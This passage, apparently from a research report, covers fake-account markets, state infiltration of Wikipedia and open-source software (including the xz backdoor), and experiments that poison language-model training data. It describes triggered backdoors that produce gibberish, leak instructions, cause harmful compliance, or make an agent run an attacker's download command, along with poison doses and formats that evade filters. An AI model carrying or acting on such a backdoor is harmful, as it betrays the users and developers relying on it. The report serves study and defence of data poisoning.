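The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) puts the average price of a code to verify a fake account, over the year to July 2025, at $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only 26 cents in the United States, ten cents in Britain and eight cents in Russia. It attributes the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Worldwide, a code cost an average of eight cents for Meta, ten cents for X or Instagram, and $1.02 for WhatsApp. These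 are averages of advertised prices, with more weight given to sellers with more stock, according to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*. Buyers may have paid more or less.

The quality of phone numbers also varies by seller. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Platforms recognise and reject many of the cheap virtual numbers, so sellers who want reliable results need physical SIM cards and banks of phones to hold them, which raises the price of numbers that work.

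An attacker cares about the cost of an account that survives. If an account costs *p* and a share *s* of accounts survive, each survivor costs *p* / *s*. Thomas and colleagues reported average prices of three cents for accounts without a confirmed email address and 4.7 cents for accounts with one. This rough calculation assumes that 92% of both kinds survived before the purge, since Twitter suspended 8% of the idle accounts, and that prices stayed the same afterwards.

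| Situation | Price per account | Share surviving | Cost per surviving account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No email confirmation | 3.0 cents | 92% | 3.3 cents |
| Email confirmation | 4.7 cents | 92% | 5.1 cents |
| Just after the purge | 4.7 cents | 10% | 47 cents |
| Two weeks later | 4.7 cents | 46% | 10.2 cents |

Email confirmation raised the cost of a surviving account by more than half, but the increase was less than two cents. The purge briefly multiplied the cost by nine. A spammer who earns 20 cents from each account before losing it would make money in every situation except the days just after the purge. Some merchants replaced accounts that stopped working for free, so they would have borne part of the cost. Accounts used for spam also stop working sooner than idle ones, which would make all four figures too low.

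Phone verification is a bigger obstacle to creating fake accounts than email verification. In 2012 and 2013, merchants asked between 45 cents and $1.50 for a phone-verified Facebook account, and ten cents for one without phone verification. Sellers at the time advertised the verification alone at 10 to 15 cents in bulk, and it has not become more expensive since. In 2025, a code for Meta averaged eight cents. Finished accounts can cost even less. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found Instagram accounts on sale for under one euro cent, presumably because the sellers had a cheaper way to register them.

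A high price for fake accounts in one country does not protect its people on most platforms, because attackers can buy accounts wherever they are cheapest. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election, and few readers will notice where it was registered. On WhatsApp and Telegram, however, users can often see a phone number's country code, so an attacker may need local numbers.

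Governments can act against the sellers. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in 2025. That October, police shut down a network that had supported more than 49 million fake accounts, according to ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide*. Russia has banned the registration of accounts for third parties, but the Cambridge team found that sellers only stopped offering Russian numbers and kept selling numbers from other countries.

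### What platforms remove, and what they count

Platforms publish far larger numbers than these researchers do. Meta said it acted on about 1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 1.4 billion in the previous quarter and 2.2 billion in early 2019. In 2023, Google said Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day and stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google also said it found 40 billion spammy web pages a day in 2020. After it changed its ranking systems and spam rules in March 2024, it reported 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content in search results.

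These totals show that automated filters can handle enormous volumes, but they are a much weaker measure of how well the filters work, because a total depends on the number of attempts as well as the share caught. The halving of Meta's count since 2019 could mean that fewer people tried to create fake accounts, that Meta blocked more attempts at registration (which the count excludes), or that the fakes became harder to spot.

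Percentages can mislead in the same way. Meta regularly reports that it found over 99% of the fake accounts it acted on before any user reported them, but that figure excludes accounts nobody noticed. Gmail's 99.9% blocking rate would still let through up to 15 million bad messages a day, and Google can count a miss only if a user or a later check identifies it.

Meta's estimate of how many fake accounts remain is more useful. Based on a sample of accounts, Meta estimated that fakes made up about 3% of Facebook's monthly users in early 2025, or roughly 90 million accounts. The estimate still depends on reviewers recognising fakes.

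The tests in Riga avoid that problem because the researchers paid for the fake activity and know which accounts produced it. In autumn 2025 they bought about 100,000 likes, comments, shares and views from 30,011 accounts on seven platforms. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of those accounts, compared with 13% in 2024 and about 20% in 2021.

Removal rates varied widely around that average. VKontakte, a Russian network, removed 96% of the accounts and X removed 82%. YouTube and Bluesky each removed 55%, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%. X's result is surprising given its staff cuts and its slow response to Doppelgänger. These bots, which click on whatever a customer pays for, may be much easier to detect automatically than a political campaign.

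Removing an account also does not always undo what it did. Although VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts, about 70% of the engagement the researchers bought there remained after four weeks. The figure was 79% on Facebook and 43% on X. TikTok cleaned up posts that the researchers reported, but left similar activity on posts they had not reported. In an earlier test, more than 95% of the fake accounts that NATO StratCom COE reported were still active three weeks later.

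### When the buyer is a state

A spammer gives up when the cost of a surviving account, *p* / *s*, exceeds what the account earns, but a government with a budget *B* can still buy *B* × *s* / *p* surviving accounts. If the cost per surviving account rises tenfold, the government can buy a tenth as many with the same budget, or it can spend more.

Fake accounts cost little by a state's standards. Replacing the 7,704 Facebook accounts that Meta removed from Spamouflage would cost about $3,600 at 47 cents each, the highest figure in the table above. If each account needed a phone code at the Japanese price of $4.93, the bill would be about $38,000, roughly a third of what Doppelgänger's operators spent on advertisements before their first takedown. Running the accounts and finding them an audience would add to the expense, but no realistic price for an account would stop an operation on this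 scale.

States seem to buy from the same markets, and Spamouflage probably bought many of its Pages there. NATO StratCom COE lists "state-level actors" among the customers for fake engagement, and its researchers found purchased engagement on 52 official government pages, including those of two presidents. That alone does not prove the governments paid for it, because anyone can buy likes for someone else's page.

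The Cambridge team found that the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. It found no such pattern on Facebook or Instagram. The researchers suspect influence operations, which is plausible, but local parties and ordinary fraudsters might also want more accounts before an election.

Where states buy fake accounts from ordinary merchants, defences against spammers affect states too. A platform that buys accounts from a merchant and learns to recognise them will catch that merchant's other accounts, whoever bought them. Merchants also depend on commercial buyers, who accounted for more than 90% of purchased engagement by NATO StratCom COE's estimate. If spammers stopped buying, some merchants would probably close, and governments would lose convenient suppliers.

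But governments have alternatives to this market. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, said state actors are hard to see in it because they often use their own "closed-loop infrastructure", although he suspects they outsource some of the work. A government that controls a mobile operator can presumably issue itself as many phone numbers as it needs. It also doesn't depend on card payments from customers, which a bank could refuse. The nearest equivalent is to sanction a government's contractors, but one contractor, the Social Design Agency, kept buying advertisements from Meta after the EU sanctioned it.

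Someone who wants to plant text in a pretraining corpus may not need accounts. A website requires a domain and a server, which Levchenko and colleagues found were the two things spammers could replace most easily. Filtering still raises the cost of each document that reaches the corpus, which equals the cost of publishing a page divided by the probability that the page is included. Suppose copying and translating an article costs a tenth of a cent, and one page in 1,000 gets through. A thousand planted documents would then cost $1,000. If developers made their filters ten times as strict, the cost would rise to $10,000, which might deter someone selling pills but would be a minor expense for a government.

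## Cases of infiltration at Wikipedia and in open-source software

A government can buy thousands of fake accounts for a few thousand dollars, but new accounts have little power on Wikipedia or in open-source projects, where experienced contributors can quickly undo their changes. The most serious attacks on both have come from people who first gained a trusted role that let them, for example, block other editors or release a new version of a program.

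AI developers train models on both Wikipedia and open-source software. Wikipedia supplied about 3% of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*. Models learn to program largely from public code. Unpaid volunteers do most of the work of defending Wikipedia and many of the small programs that larger ones depend on.

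### How Wikipedia catches bad edits

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and the changes usually appear immediately. Automated filters block some edits before publication. On the English edition, a program called ClueBot NG scores new edits for likely vandalism and undoes the worst ones within seconds. Volunteer patrollers then review a feed of recent changes, and other editors keep watchlists of articles they care about.

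The editors of each language edition choose administrators, who can protect a disputed article so that only established accounts can change it. On the English edition, articles on the most contentious topics often require an account to be 30 days old and have 500 edits. A blacklist blocks new links to certain websites. Editors can also request an investigation of suspected sockpuppets, accounts that one person runs under different names. A few trusted volunteers then compare the accounts' internet addresses. Outside researchers can build on this work. ISD's *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (2022) started with 86 banned editors of the article on the Russo-Ukrainian war and searched other pages for links to state-affiliated sites.

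These layers remove crude vandalism quickly. Fernanda Viégas and colleagues found in 2004 that editors repaired half of all mass deletions within about three minutes. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker later studied four periods in 2011 when ClueBot NG was out of service. Bad edits took almost twice as long to undo in those periods, although people eventually reverted the ones the bot would have caught.

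Plausible falsehoods can last much longer. In a 2016 study of hoax articles on English Wikipedia, Srijan Kumar and colleagues found that editors flagged about 90% within an hour of the first review, but about 1% survived for more than a year. Those figures exclude undetected hoaxes. Even a quick correction can come too late if an attacker times an edit so that it appears in a copy of Wikipedia that developers will train on.

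### Links to Pravda sites

In March 2025, DFRLab and CheckFirst reported that 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages contained 1,907 links to 162 Pravda sites. The Russian edition had 922 of the links, the Ukrainian edition had 580, and the English edition had 133. Wikipedia had more than 60 million articles in all languages, so fewer than one in 35,000 contained such a link.

The researchers interpreted the pattern as strategic, but much of it could have come from ordinary editors. Many of the Ukrainian articles documented Russian military losses and used words such as "invasion", which a pro-Russian operative would be unlikely to write. The most-cited site, a Crimean news portal from the network's early years, could easily pass for a regional news outlet. A link also adds only a web address, so Pravda's claims enter an article's text only if an editor repeats them.

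DFRLab and CheckFirst did not report what editors did about the links. Editors can delete them and blacklist the domains. A blacklist prevents new links but does not remove existing ones.

### When administrators are the problem

From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators on Croatian Wikipedia introduced far-right bias and disinformation and used their powers to block editors who objected, as Kharazian, Starbird and Hill describe in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2024). Croatia's fascist regime murdered tens of thousands of people at Jasenovac during the Second World War, but from 2017 to 2020 the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". Any training corpus that included the edition from those years probably contained that description.

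*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reports that editors started complaining around 2007. The wider community finally banned the group's leader, who had used many sockpuppets, in November 2020. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, then commissioned an assessment from an outside expert, who called the case "project capture". The expert criticised the global complaints process for failing to resolve the case and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. The expert described the group as ideologically driven, but a government could attempt the same thing.

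Kharazian and colleagues interviewed editors to find out why neighbouring editions had largely escaped capture. A shortage of volunteers does not explain the Croatian edition's capture, since it averaged 181 active editors a month, compared with 44 on the Bosnian edition and 40 on the Serbo-Croatian one. The researchers concluded that the Croatian edition was a more valuable target, that its early leaders were less open to sharing power, and that it relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on interviews about a single captured edition.

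In September 2021, the Foundation banned seven users from the Chinese edition and removed administrator powers from 12 others, as The Signpost's *News and notes* (2021) reported. A year-long investigation had centred on Wikimedians of Mainland China, an unofficial group with about 300 members. The Foundation was concerned that the group had organised votes outside Wikipedia to win administrator elections, and that someone might be extorting editors with special access. It also said that some users had suffered physical harm.

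Maggie Dennis, a vice-president of the Foundation, warned that outside groups could exploit people "because they are already trusted insiders", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2021). A government can therefore coerce an existing volunteer instead of placing an agent. Volunteers who can see editors' internet addresses are especially valuable targets, because the police could use those addresses to help identify an anonymous editor. Three weeks before the bans, the Foundation had restricted this access for people particularly vulnerable to threats.

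The extent of the Chinese government's involvement is unclear. The Foundation told the BBC that it could not "point fingers at the Chinese state", according to The Next Web's *Why Wikimedia banned seven Chinese based editors for 'infiltration'* (2021). One of the removed administrators complained in The Signpost (2021) that the Foundation had given no reasons and would not accept an appeal. The secrecy may have protected witnesses, but it also prevented outsiders from checking the accusations.

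A similar dispute followed in the Middle East and North Africa. In December 2022, the Foundation banned 16 editors, including seven administrators of Arabic Wikipedia (Kolbe, Rasberry et al., 2023). It accused them of conflict-of-interest editing but did not say whose interests they had served. Two human-rights groups, DAWN and SMEX, claimed that all 16 were Saudis working for their government. They also pointed to two Wikipedia administrators in Saudi prisons, one serving a 32-year sentence.

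The Foundation rejected this account, according to AFP's *Wikimedia disputes activist claims of Saudi 'infiltration'* (2023). In replies circulated by Andreas, a participant in the Wikimedia mailing list, the Foundation said that the 16 probably did not all live in Saudi Arabia, that many were not active in Arabic, and that the bans had nothing to do with the arrests. The investigation grew out of concerns that outside experts raised about the Persian edition. The replies undermine the claim about 16 Saudi agents, but they do not settle whether a government directed some of the editors.

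Volunteers can act faster when the attackers do not control the edition. In February 2022, French editors blocked a group called WikiZédia after eight months of activity. They had help from Vincent Bresson, a journalist who had joined Éric Zemmour's presidential campaign undercover and published a book that month describing the group. The Foundation later concluded that the group had been trying to influence a national election, and Dennis praised the volunteers for doing much of the work before her team became involved.

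Banning an editor does not undo that person's earlier edits, and any that survive can still enter training data. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, complained in *Damage Done* (2026) that the work of banned editors remained unreviewed. The group has its own dispute with Wikipedia, whose English-language editors in 2024 declared it an unreliable source on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

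### The xz Utils backdoor

The best-documented infiltration of open-source software involved XZ Utils, a small program for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, relied on it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained XZ Utils since 2009.

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a harmless improvement, followed by others. Between April and June 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about the project's slow progress and urged Collin to hand over control. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) concludes that both identities were probably fake. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". By the end of June, he was describing Jia Tan as "practically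 a co-maintainer". Jia Tan could change the code directly by December and published a first release in March 2023.

In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of XZ Utils containing a backdoor that would have let someone with a secret key run commands on certain Linux servers without logging in. Jia Tan had put part of the mechanism only in the release package, so reviewers reading the public code could not see all of it.

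Nearly everything else Jia Tan contributed seems to have been useful. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 690 changes under that name. Collin (as Larhzu, 2024) said that removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant dropping eight changes. Most of the legitimate-looking work is still in the program, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025). A spam filter can use a sender's past behaviour because most spammers cannot keep up good behaviour for years. Jia Tan did, so a system that trusted contributors with good records would have trusted this one.

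Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because login attempts on a test machine were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also noticed errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He warned the Linux distributions privately on 28 March 2024 and published *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) the next day. The post appeared about two years and five months after Jia Tan's first contribution and five weeks after the malicious release. The affected versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux.

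Przymus and Durieux (2025) say in *Wolves in the Repository* that "a stroke of luck" aided the discovery. Freund's skill also mattered, since most people would have ignored a half-second delay. But he was not looking for a backdoor, and he might have missed one that ran faster.

The attack might have failed even without him. Developers of systemd, the Linux component that connected xz to the login software, had already agreed to remove that connection while trimming unnecessary code. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, this would have defeated the backdoor, and there is speculation that the attacker rushed to finish first. But systems that combined the new xz with an older systemd would still have been at risk. After the discovery, OpenSSH's developers added their own code so that the login software no longer needed systemd's library, as Solar Designer (2024) reported on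 a security mailing list.

As of 2026, nobody had publicly identified Jia Tan (Mastronardi, *Half a Second*, 2026). According to Colomar, 676 of the changes carried the time zone of China and several other places in Asia, and the other 14 carried time zones that fit eastern Europe or the Middle East. Anyone can change a computer's clock settings, so neither group is strong evidence of Jia Tan's location. Days after the discovery, The Intercept (2024) reported that there was no indication yet whether a state had sponsored the attack.

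The attacker's patience and skill make a state a reasonable suspect, but the cost would not rule out a criminal group. One full-time engineer on an assumed $150,000 a year would have cost about $360,000 over those 29 months, or about 40% of the $900,000 on one invoice for the Hanover Institute, the website that an Israeli government agency funded.

### Protection that depends less on luck

Croatian Wikipedia editors saw the problem early but could not get anyone with enough authority to act. In the xz case, the Linux distributions acted within hours of Freund's warning, but no routine check had detected the backdoor. A project therefore needs both a way to notice a bad insider and someone outside the insider's control who can remove them.

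*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes requiring a second person to approve changes and automatically monitoring contributors' behaviour. A second approval would help because an attacker would need to deceive or recruit two people, or pose as both. However, the fake complainants on the xz mailing list suggest that whoever ran Jia Tan would have tried to supply the second reviewer too. Small projects may also struggle to find a second reviewer, as xz might have, given that Collin was already overwhelmed.

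Checking identities would make that deception harder. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a US government summit in July 2025 stressed the importance of knowing who develops and provides software. AI companies can verify the people they hire to rate answers more easily than an open project can verify volunteers. Identity checks could put Wikipedia editors in danger, because a government that obtained the records could find and threaten them.

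Software might be able to spot suspicious contributors instead. As of August 2025, nobody had tried to automate the search for behaviour like Jia Tan's in other projects, according to *Beneath the Mask*. Such a tool would be hard to test with only one confirmed case, and it might flag honest newcomers, many of whom also start with small fixes and gradually take on more work. There may be other cases to learn from. Soon after the XZ backdoor was discovered, the software groups OpenSSF and OpenJS warned of similar attempts to take over JavaScript projects, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*.

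Checking the software itself is more dependable. The xz backdoor could not work without code that Jia Tan had left out of the public repository, so a distribution that built xz from the repository instead of from Jia Tan's package would have avoided it without judging anyone's character. Arch Linux switched to building from the repository on the day Freund reported the backdoor. Computers can easily repeat this kind of check for thousands of packages, but an attacker who knows about it can try to hide everything in the public code, where human reviewers would still have to find it.

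## Training experiments with deliberately poisoned data

The XZ Utils backdoor was code that an engineer could eventually find and read, but a backdoor in a language model sits in billions of weights, which nobody can read that way. Researchers study such backdoors by planting their own. They mix specially written documents into a clean corpus, train a model on the mixture, and compare it with a model trained on the clean text alone. Pretraining is expensive, so the models in these experiments are much smaller than commercial ones.

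Some researchers report the amount of poisoned data as a number of documents and others as a share of the training data. Counting tokens allows a fairer comparison. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 1,000 tokens of English are roughly 750 words.

### The first tests on pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were planted. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first worked examples of good answers and then preference data.

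The researchers tried four attacks, each in its own set of models. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat confidential instructions from its input, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, belief poisoning, pushed the model towards one product over a rival or towards a factual mistake. Every attack except harmful compliance still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor was the most reliable and worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. It was also the only attack the researchers tried at lower doses, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens.

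In the one attack that failed, the models could not give coherent answers to harmful requests containing the trigger even before safety training, so that training had no working backdoor to remove. A more complicated behaviour may require more planted text or a more capable model.

### Count against rate

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results could not show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. The difference matters for commercial models, because poisoning even 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus means planting 100 million tokens. An attacker would have to plant more text as corpora grow if success depends on the share, but could rely on the same few documents if it depends on the number.

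In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on poisoned data. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest of these trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were smaller models that trained on half or double that ratio. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data and trained each combination of model size, data amount and poison count three times.

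The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

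The number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data because ordinary documents do not contain the trigger. Adding more ordinary documents therefore does little to undo the effect of the poisoned ones. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any remaining dilution.

Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three sizes.

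The researchers tested the 250-document figure on one simple behaviour, straight after pretraining, so 250 documents may not be enough for other backdoors. The number needed also depends on the training settings. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, changing only the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, changed the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular name. The lists contained no German, but they can carry faint statistical traces of the model that wrote them. When the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other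 users without the German instruction, which reduced the poisoned share of the data from 100% to under 5%. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it did not.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists helped the attack because training cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the task unless some similar examples lack the name. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and adding unrelated clean data weakened it. Almost all of a web corpus is unrelated to any given set of planted documents, so the help from similar clean data probably matters more in post-training, where datasets contain many similar tasks. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

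The poisoning rate is still a sensible measure for an attacker who wants to make all of a model's answers worse, because the corrupted text then competes with the whole corpus. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how corrupting a given share of the training tokens harms a model's predictions of clean text, and reports more damage in larger models.

### A backdoor in an agent

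A backdoored AI agent that can run commands on a computer could do much more harm than a model that outputs gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made an agent try to download and run a program from an attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then turned the models into command-line agents through clean post-training, which consisted of worked examples, preference data and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

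One kind of trigger the researchers tested was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that could turn up in a user's own request. With the ordinary text, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. The rare string worked on far fewer prompts, with rates of 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1% for the same three model sizes.

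Allowing 32 tries raises these numbers considerably. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^32

which is about 28% even when *p* is only 1%. On a single try, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary text and 1.8% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues argue that 32 tries is the fairer test, because many users may run the same agent many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attack on a whole user base, but a single user's risk per request is closer to the single-try figure.

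Ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, and without the trigger the finished agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of outputs. Planted documents worked far better when written as ordinary technical prose than as mock conversations. For the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger, the prose version succeeded 92.7% of the time and the conversation version 3.2%. A filter that looks for chat transcripts in web text would therefore miss the more dangerous version.

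The headline result, an agent that obeyed the attacker 92.7% of the time, required about 500,000 planted documents of roughly 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues also tried much lower doses, but at 4 billion parameters they mostly used the weaker, rare trigger, and they trained only one model per dose. At a rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents and 500,000 tokens, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. On single tries the rate was 0.07%. Without the trigger, the rate on the same tasks was 0%, so the backdoor had survived, but it was very weak. These results therefore don't show that 2,500 documents can produce the 92.7% rate.

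With 250 documents, all five models had a success rate of 0%. This does not contradict the gibberish experiments, because these documents were short. Together, the 250 contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as many as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. The behaviour was also more complicated than producing gibberish and had to survive post-training.

The low-dose runs do not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this kind of attack. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens reached 0.8%. The difference could be due to dilution, but it could also be chance, because results varied widely between supposedly identical runs. In the main experiment, three 1.7-billion-parameter models with the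 rare trigger ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

### Planted preferences

The Pravda network's output is closer to belief poisoning than to gibberish or malicious commands. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. For each of three such pairs, they wrote 60 short questions and answers, planted 40 of them repeatedly, and kept 20 for testing. They tested whether a model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

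At 1.3 billion parameters, a clean model favoured the chosen company 52.5% of the time. A poison rate of 0.1% raised this by 19 points to 71.5%, and a rate of 0.001%, about 520,000 tokens, raised it by 11.2 points. After post-training on clean worked examples, these increases shrank to 2.6 and 2.3 points. Smaller models kept more of the effect. At 65 million parameters, the 0.1% rate still added 7.4 points after post-training.

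The table puts the main results in common units. "Before" and "after" refer to clean post-training.

| Experiment | Planted tokens | Poison rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: gibberish, up to 7 billion parameters | 1 million | 0.001% | Clear effect after |
| Souly and colleagues: gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Clear effect before |
| Hu and colleagues: agent, ordinary trigger, 4 billion parameters | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts after |
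| Hu and colleagues: agent, rare trigger, 4 billion parameters | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% of prompts after |
| Hu and colleagues: agent, rare trigger, 4 billion parameters | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts after |
| Graf and colleagues: preference, 1.3 billion parameters | 52 million | 0.1% | +19.0 points before, +2.6 after |
| Graf and colleagues: preference, 1.3 billion parameters | 520,000 | 0.001% | +11.2 points before, +2.3 after |

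Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that planted preferences did survive post-training. They planted 100 million tokens across 100 comparisons, or about 1 million each if they divided them evenly, while Graf and colleagues used 52 million on a single comparison in their largest model, so a bigger dose does not explain why the preferences survived in the earlier study. The two teams used different post-training data, which may have had different effects. Zhang and colleagues also planted their text in the formats of five chatbots, which may have helped the preference carry over to a new chat format.

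The beliefs tested in these comparisons were probably among the easiest to change, since the clean models were almost evenly split. None of these experiments tested whether a few fluent articles in real publications, like those from the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed, could outweigh many crude ones.

### Why backdoors might outlast beliefs

Post-training erased most of a planted preference in one experiment but left an agent's backdoor almost intact in another. This may be because ordinary text about Boeing and Airbus counteracts the planted preference, while clean training data rarely includes the backdoor's trigger.

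A simple formula captures the idea. Suppose a corpus contains *m* planted statements on a subject and *t* ordinary ones that point the other way. The planted share is

*m* / (*m* + *t*)

A thousand planted statements about a topic make up 1% of the total if there are 99,000 ordinary ones, and half if there are only 1,000. Almost no ordinary text contains a backdoor's trigger, so planted examples make up close to 100% of the text that does, regardless of the size of the corpus. The attacker therefore needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern.

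This explanation is an interpretation that nobody has tested directly, but some evidence supports it. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements about 52 well-established facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% this rose to 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. The training text contained only these statements, which makes it very unlike a web corpus.

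True claims may have a slight advantage in training. According to *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), models trained on contradictory answers to the same question tend to prefer the correct one. Part of this preference can arise because correct answers agree with one another while wrong answers vary. A propaganda network that repeats one false claim on hundreds of sites would remove that part of the advantage.

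Research on image models offers an analogy for the backdoor half of the explanation. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that conventional backdoors rely on parts of a network that clean images rarely activate. The researchers also built a backdoor that used the same parts as clean images, so backdoors don't have to rely on rarely activated parts.

Other evidence fits less well with the idea that ordinary text on a subject protects a model against planted text. Churina and colleagues found larger shifts on concrete, widely known facts than on specialised ones, although widely known facts should appear in more ordinary text. General chat and safety examples are also unlikely to have included many comparisons of Boeing and Airbus, yet training on them nearly erased the planted preference. Post-training may have changed how the model answers in general, weakening habits it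 had picked up from planted text.

A direct test would plant a belief and a backdoor in the same model, using the same number of tokens for each and the same post-training. It would then vary the amount of ordinary text about the belief. If the explanation is right, more of that text should weaken the planted belief but leave the backdoor about as strong. Adding clean documents in which the trigger appears and nothing unusual follows should weaken the backdoor.

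If it is right, belief poisoning should also work best in data voids, where *t* is small. A government would then gain more by flooding an obscure topic or a small language with text than by trying to change what a model learns about a famous war. Audits of models trained on Chinese state media provide some evidence on this.

### How clean training weakens a backdoor

Backdoors fade under further clean training, but often slowly. Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model five batches of poisoned text near the end of a 143,000-batch pretraining run, then trained it on nearly 1,000 clean batches. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further reduction took many more batches than the last. In other runs, the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned text, although every backdoor had started with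 an almost perfect success rate. The clean training lasted only about 1% as long as a full pretraining run, and longer training might have weakened the backdoors further.

Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. The backdoor made these models switch to German, so Souly and colleagues trained them to answer German questions in English. After 2,000 such examples, the backdoor's success rate in the 6.9-billion-parameter model fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples brought it below 30%. This repair requires knowing which behaviour to look for, but not the trigger.

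*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted while a model was being trained on worked examples. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Later preference training on clean data deactivated the backdoor. The clean data rewarded harmless answers, so it targeted the same behaviour that the backdoor had changed.

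Post-training did not have this effect on the command-line agent. With the ordinary-text trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter agent was 92.0% after the worked examples, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can discourage only outputs a model produces, and this agent almost never produced the malicious command without the trigger. To discourage the command, a developer would have had to include the trigger by chance or penalise such commands specifically.

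### The gap between these models and commercial ones

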